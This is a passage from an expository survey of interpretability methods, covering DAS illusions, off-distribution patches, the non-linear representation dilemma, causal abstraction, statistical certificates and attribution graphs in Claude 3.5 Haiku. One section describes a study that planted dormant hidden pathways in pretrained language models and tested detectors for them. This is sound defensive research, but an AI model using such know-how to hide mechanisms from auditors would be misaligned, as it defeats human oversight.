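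A transformer's MLPs have room for many such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs a vector with only 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for information about which name comes first in the indirect-object task. They searched the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, although it lies between the heads that send this information and the heads that use it. For comparison, they also searched the running vector just after that layer.

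| What they patched | MLP: drop in logit difference, % | MLP: answers changed, % | Running vector: drop in logit difference, % | Running vector: answers changed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7 | 4.2 | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Only its connected part | 13.5 | 0.2 | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Only its disconnected part | 0 | 0 | 13.9 | 0.4 |
| All activations at that place | −8 | 0 | 123.6 | 54.8 |

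A drop above 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average. For the running vector, the "connected" part is the part that the three main name movers can read when computing where to attend. In the MLP, patching one direction had a substantial effect, but patching all the activations, which include that direction, slightly helped the model give the right answer. Removing the direction's disconnected part also removed most of its effect. Neither happened in the running vector, where DAS seems to have found a direction that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is not evidence that training put the information there.

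They found the same pattern with facts. Patching one direction in the larger GPT-2 XL could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but not after they removed the direction's disconnected part. They also showed that the fact-editing method ROME acts much like an intervention on a single direction, which also stops working without its disconnected part. That would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them, because the edit can open an unused route to the output.

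### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include several developers of DAS, object to calling these results illusions. They think the patches reveal true facts about the geometry of a network's representations. They also argue that Makelov and colleagues' check can reject good directions, and they use the toy network to prove it.

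Everyone agrees that unit c carries the signal. The connected part of its direction (1, 0, 0) is (0.2, 0, 0.4). Patching with this shorter vector moves the output from −1 to −0.6, which is 20% of the full change. If losing most of its effect in this way made a direction an illusion, this genuine direction would count as one.

However, the 20% comes from the vector being short. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one. With (0.2, 0, 0.4) rescaled to that length, the patch adds (0.4, 0, 0.8) and the output becomes 1, so nothing is lost. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. The check is still useless here because the output is a single number, so only one direction feeds it, and the connected part of the misleading mixture, once rescaled, is exactly the same vector. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 outputs,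 so this problem doesn't directly apply there.

Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the experiments are more persuasive. The direction in GPT-2's MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, which they would consider a failure to find anything, since their own work with DAS has reached about 85% on another task. A large relative drop in logit difference can also be trivial in practice. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference has halved, but the answer is the same. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. That tests only whether some direction can transfer the source's answer, which a trained direction nearly always can do.

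Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the point about small effects. Circuits often spread a signal over several components, and three components as strong as this one would reliably change the answer. Their directions for the name task also worked on new names and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain that result. The row for the whole MLP seems to be their best evidence, because it doesn't require deciding how to split a direction into parts.

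The underlying disagreement is about what a successful patch is for. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the toy network the distinction between c and the mixture is artificial, because rotating the three axes can swap their roles. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the running vector that bypasses them. Either direction can be used to control the output. The choice matters for understanding how the network computes its answer, and for predicting whether the patch will still work after more training, because d normally feeds nothing, so training could change it without affecting any ordinary output.

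### Activations that no ordinary input produces

The patched activation (−1, 0, 1) is off-distribution, because e is never 1 in an ordinary run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that such activations are hard to avoid. Suppose that a network's activations for one class of inputs fill a disc with centre m and radius r. Let the source be m + (r, 0) and the base m + (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. Patching the first coordinate from the source into the base gives m + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

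√(r² + r²) = r√2

This is about 41% further from the centre than any natural activation. Each coordinate has an ordinary value, but the combination is new. The argument holds for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, because that is the only shape in which every coordinate can vary freely without leaving it. Grant and colleagues also measured the shift for three common kinds of intervention, including DAS and sparse-autoencoder reconstructions. In each case the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other.

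An intervention can move an activation outside its natural range without doing any harm. If later layers multiply the activation h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v changes nothing downstream. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 5 has no effect, even if a 5 never naturally occurs with the rest of the activation. Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural range pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention.

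Their example has four activations, h₁ to h₄, feeding three units:

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network chooses class A if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two natural activations. To change the network's choice from class B to class A, the experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

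| Activation (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B activation after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B activation after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both changed activations now count as class A, as expected, but the first does so through a pathway that natural activations never use. Its whole sum comes from u₃, which is 0 for every natural activation of either class. Moving this changed activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations brings the sum back to 0.

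A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed if an experimenter tests only contexts in which it doesn't change the output. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a further input and a third class. After the intervention, some values of that input made the network choose the third class, which they would not have done in an ordinary run.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a term to DAS training that penalises distance from natural activations. The distance is measured to the average of natural activations that have the variable values the intervention should produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without lowering the IIA. In a small artificial task, a version of the penalty also helped the learned directions transfer to classes left out of training. But the penalty reduces both harmless and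 pernicious departures from natural activations, and they had no general way to tell the two apart.

### Planting a hidden pathway in a language model

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made that problem measurable by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used subject-verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Each planted unit computes

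a = max(0, uᵀx − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP at the last word, u is a fixed direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of uᵀx on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore 0 on all these prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. If an intervention pushes uᵀx above b, the unit activates and can push the model towards one of the answers.

Liu and Chen planted pathways of four kinds:

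- new units that write directly to the model's output;
- units that add to the activation of one existing neuron;
- units that spread the same push over 64 existing neurons;
- units that spread it over 128 neurons while keeping each neuron inside its natural range, so that only the combination is unusual.

They ran 1,405,500 interventions, including full patches, average differences and several forms of DAS. Because they could switch the pathways off, they could label each success exactly. If the model gave the intended answer with the pathways on but not with them off, the intervention had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

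They then scored several methods for detecting these cases. Each score is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The obvious method is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. Two such measures, based on the nearest natural activations, scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on either task. Wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural activations than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the model's decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Two more elaborate measures sometimes did better, but not consistently.

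Their own test looks at what happens after the patch:

1. For every neuron in the later MLPs, record its range on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Repeat the patched run, forcing each neuron to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the answer's lead over its rival disappears, as a share of the model's typical lead.

Suppose the typical lead is 4 logits. If a patched answer leads by 3 before clamping and trails by 1 afterward, its lead has fallen by 4 and the score is 1. A departure that leaves the neurons in later layers unchanged scores 0.

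The table shows how well the methods detected wrong-mechanism successes. "Visible" covers the first three kinds of pathway, which push individual neurons outside their ranges. The method in the last column moves each layer's activations towards nearby natural ones, then clamps them.

| Model and task | Nearest-neighbour distance, visible | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in range | Moving and clamping, in range |
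|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, pronouns | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
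| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Clamping worked well on the visible pathways, but Liu and Chen treat this as a sanity check because they had planted exactly the kind of activity the test is meant to detect. For the newly added units, clamping is almost the same as switching them off. The in-range pathways are a harder and more informative test, and clamping was weak on them in most cases. Moving the activations first helped considerably on some models but not on others.

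Some of the figures are also unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and the clamping score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The comparison between distance and clamping was much more stable, and on the larger models the ordering was the same for every random seed.

Liu and Chen also used the planted pathways to test Makelov and colleagues' warning about DAS. When they trained DAS on models with visible pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task got more than half of their lead from those pathways. On agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen. When they barred DAS from the directions most likely to hold the genuine signal, it still succeeded on 8–26% of pronoun examples, mostly through the planted pathways. A high IIA can therefore come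 from a pathway that no benchmark prompt uses, if that pathway is easier for training to exploit.

Without a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers, nearly all of unrestricted DAS's successes on the pronoun task in GPT-2 came from the pathways. Adding the penalty cut that share to under 5%, and DAS still succeeded on 87–89% of examples. The penalty did not fix the restricted version of DAS, whose remaining successes still came almost entirely from visible pathways.

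### Looking for hidden pathways in unmodified models

Planted pathways can show what a detector is able to find, but not how often similar pathways occur naturally. Liu and Chen therefore ran the clamping test on the four models without planted pathways. In three of them, they also ran it on the indirect-object task. They counted the successes in which clamping removed more than the model's typical lead. For standard interventions, these made up at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen.

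The low rates are reassuring only about pathways that the test can detect. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes from the visible kinds of pathway, but at most 2.6% of those from the in-range kind. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last word, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention heads or other positions. Liu and Chen patched the running vector, where Makelov and colleagues had also found a direction that the model really uses. The low rates are therefore not evidence about patches inside an MLP, where the original dispute began.

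The restricted form of DAS gave a more mixed result. In Pythia-6.9B, with only the main direction of variation and the ordinary DAS direction excluded, it succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of these successes failed the clamping test. The most likely explanation is that the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of the restricted successes on agreement failed the test (49 of 154 in one setting and 47 of 155 in another), as did 12–14% of those on pronouns. All of these failures involved patches at the last word, where full patches had produced none. The failing patches relied on normally active neurons that they had pushed outside their usual range.

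Liu and Chen call these cases candidates. If clamping disturbs later layers, it can exaggerate how much an answer depends on unusual activity. An unmodified model also has no planted pathway to switch off as a check.

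## What can be proved from passing the tests

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is evidence for an algorithm only if a wrong algorithm would have scored lower. That depends largely on the alignment map, the function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction has no such limit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a limit, a perfect score is not evidence for any particular algorithm, because under fairly mild assumptions, some map produces that score for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task.

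### Why an unlimited map always succeeds

Consider again the network that adds three digits, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that a certain layer stores x + y, and a rival hypothesis is that it stores y + z. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 9, 5), patching should give 13 + 3 = 16 under the first hypothesis and 1 + 14 = 15 under its rival. A single patch can't give both answers, but each alignment map defines its own patch, and one can build a map for either hypothesis:

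1. The network has 1,000 possible inputs, so the layer has 1,000 natural activation vectors. Give each vector a code, which is a list of as many numbers as the vector has entries. Choose the codes so that every single number in a code is enough to identify the input.
2. Let the first number of the code stand for the algorithm's variable. Because it identifies the input, a lookup table can turn it into x + y, or into y + z.
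3. To patch, take the first number from the source's code and the rest from the base's. This mixed code belongs to none of the 1,000 inputs, so it has no activation vector yet. But it identifies both the base and the source, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer.
4. Find an unused activation vector that makes the later layers output that answer, and assign the mixed code to it.

There are 999,000 pairs with a different base and source, so the last step needs 999,000 unused vectors. These are easy to find because activations are real numbers, and an output that scores clearly higher than the alternatives still does so after a tiny change to the activation. The finished map is in effect a table of 999,000 answers computed with the algorithm. The network contributes only the ability to output a given number when its activations have the right values.

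The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer, for algorithms with several variables. It covers the kind of intervention that IIA uses, where every patched value comes from a run on a real input. It rests on five assumptions:

- One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
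- For every layer and every possible output, some activation vector makes the later layers produce that output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task on ordinary inputs.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second assumption, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail because some language models can't make every word in their vocabulary the top choice, though this seems rare in practice. Because of the last assumption, the theorem doesn't cover networks that get the task wrong, but the experiments do.

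### Perfect scores from random networks

A suitable map might exist but be impossible to find by training. To check whether training could find one, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can learn more complicated maps when it has more layers. They tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million weights on indirect-object sentences. Their algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second, and it outputs the other name.

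The learned maps reached an IIA of 100% in models of every size with random weights, even though these models cannot do the task without patching. A patch from a different sentence changes the model's activations, and training can shape the map so that the changed activations produce the right name.

Training the language model allowed simpler maps to work. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every checkpoint, even before training, when the weights were random. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only as training went on, and a rotation came close only in the fully trained model. The complexity of the map a network needs may therefore be more informative than the best score a map achieves. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more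 complex map. This is the dilemma in their title, and researchers who train probes have argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it.

In Sutter and colleagues' main experiments, the test sentences were new, but their names also appeared in the training sentences. When they used separate sets of names for training and testing, they found no map that worked for the 410-million-weight random model. The trained model still scored perfectly with a complex map and fairly well with a rotation. The random model's earlier perfect scores therefore seem to have depended on what the map had learned about particular names. Testing with names held out of training is an easy way to detect this.

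However, new inputs do not always expose a wrong algorithm. In another experiment, a small network received three pairs of vectors and had to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", where p, q and r are true when the first, second and third pairs match. This formula always has the same answer as "q and (p or r)". Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to make a network follow the first formula. With rotations, the correct algorithm scored almost perfectly and the other about 75%. With complex maps, the difference almost vanished, even on vectors that were not in the training data. The same happened when they trained a network to follow the second formula. Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, but the comparison favours them because this training had placed each variable in its own neurons.

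### Which maps to allow

The simplest reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This restriction is more than a convenience, because the next layer usually starts by multiplying its input by a matrix and so can use linearly stored information directly. But some networks store information nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols. They store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size, which no rotation can separate. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, but nearly all the research they cite on language models looks only for linear structure, so it would probably have missed such a case. Sutter and colleagues also sometimes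 found a higher IIA with a rotation than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task itself.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem long before interpretability researchers did. They argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states will do, almost any object carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues respond with a two-step definition. The first step redescribes the system's variables using a one-to-one translation from some admissible class, and the second checks whether the computation is a causal abstraction of the redescribed system. One of their examples shows that the result depends on which translations are admissible.

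The task is again to say whether two pairs of symbols are alike. The obvious circuit computes B₁ (the first pair matches) and B₂ (the second pair matches), then compares them. An odder circuit computes the final answer D₂ directly from all four symbols. It also has a unit D₁ that records whether the first pair matches, but never uses it. We can define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as "D₁ equals D₂". On ordinary inputs both definitions are always correct, because one check and the final answer together determine the other check. Under these definitions, the odd circuit carries out the obvious algorithm.

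An intervention that sets B₁ to "no match" should change the answer, but overwriting D₁ does nothing because D₁ is disconnected. So the experimenter must also replace the function that computes D₂ with one that reports whether the second pair fails to match, which means building the step that the circuit was supposed to contain. Allowing only linear translations would exclude this translation, since "D₁ equals D₂" is not a linear function of the two units.

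Geiger and colleagues connect the choice of maps to the condition that an activation can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. Suppose a network follows the pair-checking algorithm except that it treats two particular symbols as the same when they differ. A researcher could add that exception to the algorithm, and the revised version would fit the network perfectly. But the network would then count as following an odd rule correctly rather than making a mistake about the symbols. Researchers can say that it misrepresents them only if they prefer the simpler algorithm, even though it fits slightly worse. If a map can accommodate every discrepancy, no behavior counts as a mistake, which is a good reason to limit maps. This doesn't tell researchers where to set the limit, so it doesn't resolve Sutter and colleagues' dilemma.

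### Blocks of coordinates that keep their meaning

Another way to limit maps is to forbid mixing. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study explanations that divide a representation into blocks of coordinates and compute one concept from each block. A second training run may encode the same information in different coordinates, so they ask which changes of coordinates leave such explanations intact.

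Two kinds of change are provably always safe, alone or together. A researcher can make any invertible change inside a block, however nonlinear, and can reorder the coordinates while keeping track of which ones belong to which concept. Any change that isn't one of these or a combination of them breaks at least one possible explanation built on the same blocks.

A small example shows how mixing coordinates can damage an explanation. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1 and stand for one concept each. Define new coordinates y₁ and y₂, where y₂ = x₂ and y₁ is 1 exactly when x₁ and x₂ differ. This loses no information, but setting the first concept to 0 now requires copying y₂ into y₁ rather than fixing y₁ at a constant. Reading the first concept also requires both coordinates, so it no longer has a block to itself. Some explanations survive mixing by luck. For example, if a concept depends only on whether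 two coordinates differ, flipping both according to a third coordinate from another block doesn't change it.

The practical advice is to intervene on whole blocks, because the coordinates inside a block may differ from one training run to the next. Consistent with this, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable autoencoder features still spanned much the same region each time. In a small experiment with artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions on blocks between separately trained autoencoders with approximately the same effects. The theorem assumes the blocks and the exact abstraction, though, so researchers who use it to decide what they can safely ignore need other evidence that their blocks are right.

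### Naming the quantity and the rival explanations

Joshi and colleagues conclude from problems like these that a study should name the exact quantity it aims to estimate (the estimand), the class of interventions it uses, and the set of explanations that fit its evidence equally well (the equivalence class). The quantity is identifiable if it has the same value under every explanation in that set.

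In the adding network, for example, a researcher can patch the whole of location L to find which digits affect the output through L. The results would be the same whether L stores the sum x + y or the two digits separately, so those two explanations stay in the same class until the researcher also patches parts of L.

Joshi and colleagues make the same point with two pieces of iron, one of which is magnetised. The pieces look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Ordinary data can also fail to show a difference. If sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, no analysis of those texts can separate a sentiment feature from a topic feature.

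How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues suggest the following minimum requirements, but leave open which requirements are the weakest that would suffice.

| Use | Ambiguity that does no harm |
|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two classes | Any invertible linear change of coordinates, with or without a shift |
| Steering a model towards a concept | Any invertible change inside the block that holds the concept |
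| Editing individual pieces of knowledge | Only reordering single coordinates and changing their scales |

### Whether necessity needs counterfactual evidence

Joshi and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that interventions cannot establish necessity. Researchers often patch a set of components S, see the behaviour change, and call S "the mechanism". The patch shows that changing S is enough to shift the output. Necessity, they argue, is a counterfactual claim about a particular input x₀:

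y(x₀; h_S := 0) ≠ y(x₀)

The left-hand side is the output the network would have given on x₀ without S's contribution. Joshi and colleagues hold that finding this output requires a structural model that specifies what stays fixed, and that ordinary patching doesn't supply one.

This is a serious obstacle in medicine. A patient who took a drug and recovered cannot go back and refuse it, so a doctor has to infer the patient's unobserved circumstances and predict what would have happened. With a network, the experimenter knows the input and every weight, and can run x₀ again with h_S set to zero. If the model samples its words, the experimenter can reuse the same random numbers. The rerun gives the left-hand side exactly, and the network serves as the structural model. So the claim is too strong for raw activations. An average over many prompts can still hide necessity on individual ones, but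 reporting the result for each prompt avoids this.

Rerunning the network is much less conclusive when the question is about a higher-level variable, such as whether a model would have complied with a request if it had not represented the request as harmful. The answer depends on an alignment map, and two maps with the same interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) may give different answers for the same prompt. Even with the right map, many activations may count as "not harmful". Suppose the experimenter takes the part of the activations that the map assigns to this variable from ten harmless prompts and patches in each one, and the model complies six times and refuses four times. The question then has no single answer, because the result depends on which "not harmful" activation is used. An exact causal abstraction rules this out because it requires all activations that stand for the same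 value to have the same effect on the algorithm's later variables, but an approximate one does not.

The result also depends on whether later components may respond to the intervention. Removing GPT-2 small's name movers does little harm if the backup heads can respond, but holding the backups at their usual outputs would reveal a larger loss. Both are legitimate counterfactuals, and "the name movers are necessary" could refer to either. Joshi and colleagues are therefore right to ask what stays fixed, although for raw activations the experimenter can choose what to fix and run the test. They are also right that uniqueness is a further claim, because showing that S is necessary on one prompt doesn't exclude another set of components that is necessary too.

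### How much a score could change with another sample

Every score for a circuit or an algorithm also depends on which inputs and interventions the researchers happened to sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* offers a way to put limits on this error. It treats the score as an estimate of

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where X is an input and I an intervention, both drawn at random from distributions the researcher has declared, and Y is the result of one test on a scale from 0 to 1. If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, the average result is within

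√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of θ with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.030.

Researchers often watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good. Each look is another chance to be misled by a lucky streak, so the total risk of error rises above 5%. One remedy divides the 5% (δ) among all possible stopping points, allowing an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) at the nth. These shares add up to no more than δ however long the experiment runs. The researcher can then look as often as they like, but the margin at 2,000 tests widens to 0.070.

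A better method works like gambling. To test whether θ could be as low as m, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the results will be higher. After each result Y, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(Y − m)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the result. If θ really is m, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler *ever* reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore good evidence against m, whenever it happens. That is why the researcher may check the result at any time.

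The paper's language-model example restored the clean activations of 13 attention heads in corrupted runs of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Y was the share of the clean logit difference that returned, limited to between 0 and 1, and averaged 0.972. If every result were exactly 0.972 and λ stayed at its maximum of 0.5, the gambler's money when testing m = 0.90 would grow by a factor of 1.036 each time and pass 20 dollars after 85 tests. The actual method starts with a bet of zero and adjusts it along the way, and it needed 102 tests to certify that θ was at least 0.90. The simpler method needed 1,875.

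The certificate's value depends on the score and the distributions behind it. A circuit of three heads averaged 0.964 and passed the same threshold after 110 tests, so passing is no reason to prefer the circuit with 13. In an experiment on handwritten digits, a compressed network agreed with the original on 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 69% when the chance was 50%. A researcher who reports the best of many circuits also has to correct for the number tested. The paper distinguishes estimating a quantity reliably from finding out whether the explanation is correct. The method could certify a near-perfect IIA for one of Sutter and colleagues' random networks, as long as the test sentences reuse the names from training.

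### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's behaviour has one ideal explanation. Some details of any description are arbitrary, such as the numbering of heads within a layer, so the more plausible version of this claim is that all correct explanations differ only in such details. The rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted in tiny networks differed by more than that, since they included two different algorithms with perfect IIA. This doesn't refute Ayonrinde and Jaburi, because one of the algorithms may be the better explanation for reasons IIA didn't measure, but it does mean that a perfect IIA was not enough to identify the ideal explanation.

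Joshi and colleagues accept a class of equivalent explanations, provided the study says what the class contains and all its members agree on the quantity of interest. This seems the most workable standard. Someone who wants to steer a model can stop after finding the right block, while someone who wants to edit a single fact must locate the mechanism more precisely. The standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because researchers can list only the rival explanations they have thought of. Mathematical results such as that of Zaghw and colleagues can describe a whole class at once, but only under assumptions that researchers still have to check in a real network.

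A third position is that prediction and control are what matter. Neel Nanda and colleagues defended it in a December 2025 online essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, researchers should choose measurable tasks on which success would help with some ultimate goal, and judge progress by results on those tasks rather than by internal measures, such as how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations. This position is appealing after Sutter and colleagues' theorem, because a method that makes a model safer is useful whether or not anyone can prove that its explanation is the only one.

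Joshi and colleagues object that success on a substitute task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on that task but fail at the real goal. They cite probes, built on sparse autoencoders, that failed when the kind of input changed. A pragmatist can answer that researchers should use a test task closer to the real one. That is often right, and when researchers can test on the real task, they have much less need for a theory of the internals.

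Passing the tests is less convincing evidence about inputs that nobody can collect in advance, such as jailbreaks that don't exist yet, and about models that will be trained further. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, two patches control the output equally well, but further training could break one of them without changing any of the network's ordinary outputs. To choose between them, a researcher needs to know which unit the network actually uses.

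## Use on large models and reporting in published papers

Researchers developed most of these tests on small networks. Since 2025, Anthropic has also tested proposed mechanisms in its commercial Claude models, where nobody can check every rival explanation.

### Attribution graphs and replacement models

An attribution graph maps the steps by which a model arrived at its next word on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build these graphs from features rather than single neurons. To find the features, they train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the running vector at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The imitated MLP output at layer ℓ is

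ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_{k→ℓ} a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

where a_k lists the activations of the features in layer k, and W_{k→ℓ} contains what each of them adds at layer ℓ. Training reduces the difference between ŷ_ℓ and the real output, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was about 22%.

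Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half the test prompts. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the remaining error back as a constant and freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their original values. The output then matches the original exactly by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

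Freezing these values makes the graph easy to calculate. The contribution of feature s to a later feature t is

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of s and w is a fixed weight between the two features. If a_s is 4 and w is 0.5, the contribution is 2, and all such contributions add up to the total input of t. To read the graph, a researcher starts at the output word and follows the largest contributions backwards. The full graph is far too big for this, so Ameisen and colleagues remove about nine tenths of the nodes, which loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand.

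### Swapping Texas for California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut to "Austin" that skips the "Texas" step.

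Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before intervening on them in the real model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but had little effect on the features that promote naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the features that promote naming a capital and left "Texas" largely unchanged. They then suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

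The swap, which tests substitutability, is the best evidence of the three, because damage could explain why "Austin" disappears but not why "Sacramento" takes its place. The suppression experiments show that the groups affect the answer, but, like the demonstration that changed "Scar" to "Simba", they don't rule out that another group could have done the same. A further test would use the same "California" features in a question about the state's largest city. The answer should be "Los Angeles" if the features stand for the state, but not if they mainly promote "Sacramento".

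Other experiments tested persistence across contexts. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "antonym" features in English, French and Chinese prompts with "synonym" features from an English prompt. Each time, the model gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. They also found a feature, active when the model computes 36 + 59, that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature was active when the model predicted the year of a journal article, 1995, from the volume number, 36. Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

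In a study of rhyming poems, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for a possible final word, such as "rabbit", were often active before the model began the second line of a couplet. When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly sampled poems, the model ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In the one poem where they varied the position of the intervention, it worked only at the line break before the second line.

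### How strong the interventions were

Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the model's answer, so the researchers usually set them to a negative multiple of their normal values. In an acronym-completion example, multiplying one group of features by −1 had little effect, while multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. The "synonym" features started to work at about four times their normal activation, but needed six times.

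Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such strong interventions are needed because each one reaches only part of a mechanism. That is plausible, since other features and the unexplained error may contribute to the same effect. But a transcoder's features are never negative in ordinary runs, so a negative value is always off-distribution, and strongly scaling activations can trigger pathways that the model doesn't normally use. A negative value also reverses a feature's contribution instead of just removing it. The suppression experiments are therefore weaker evidence of necessity than an ordinary ablation with the same result.

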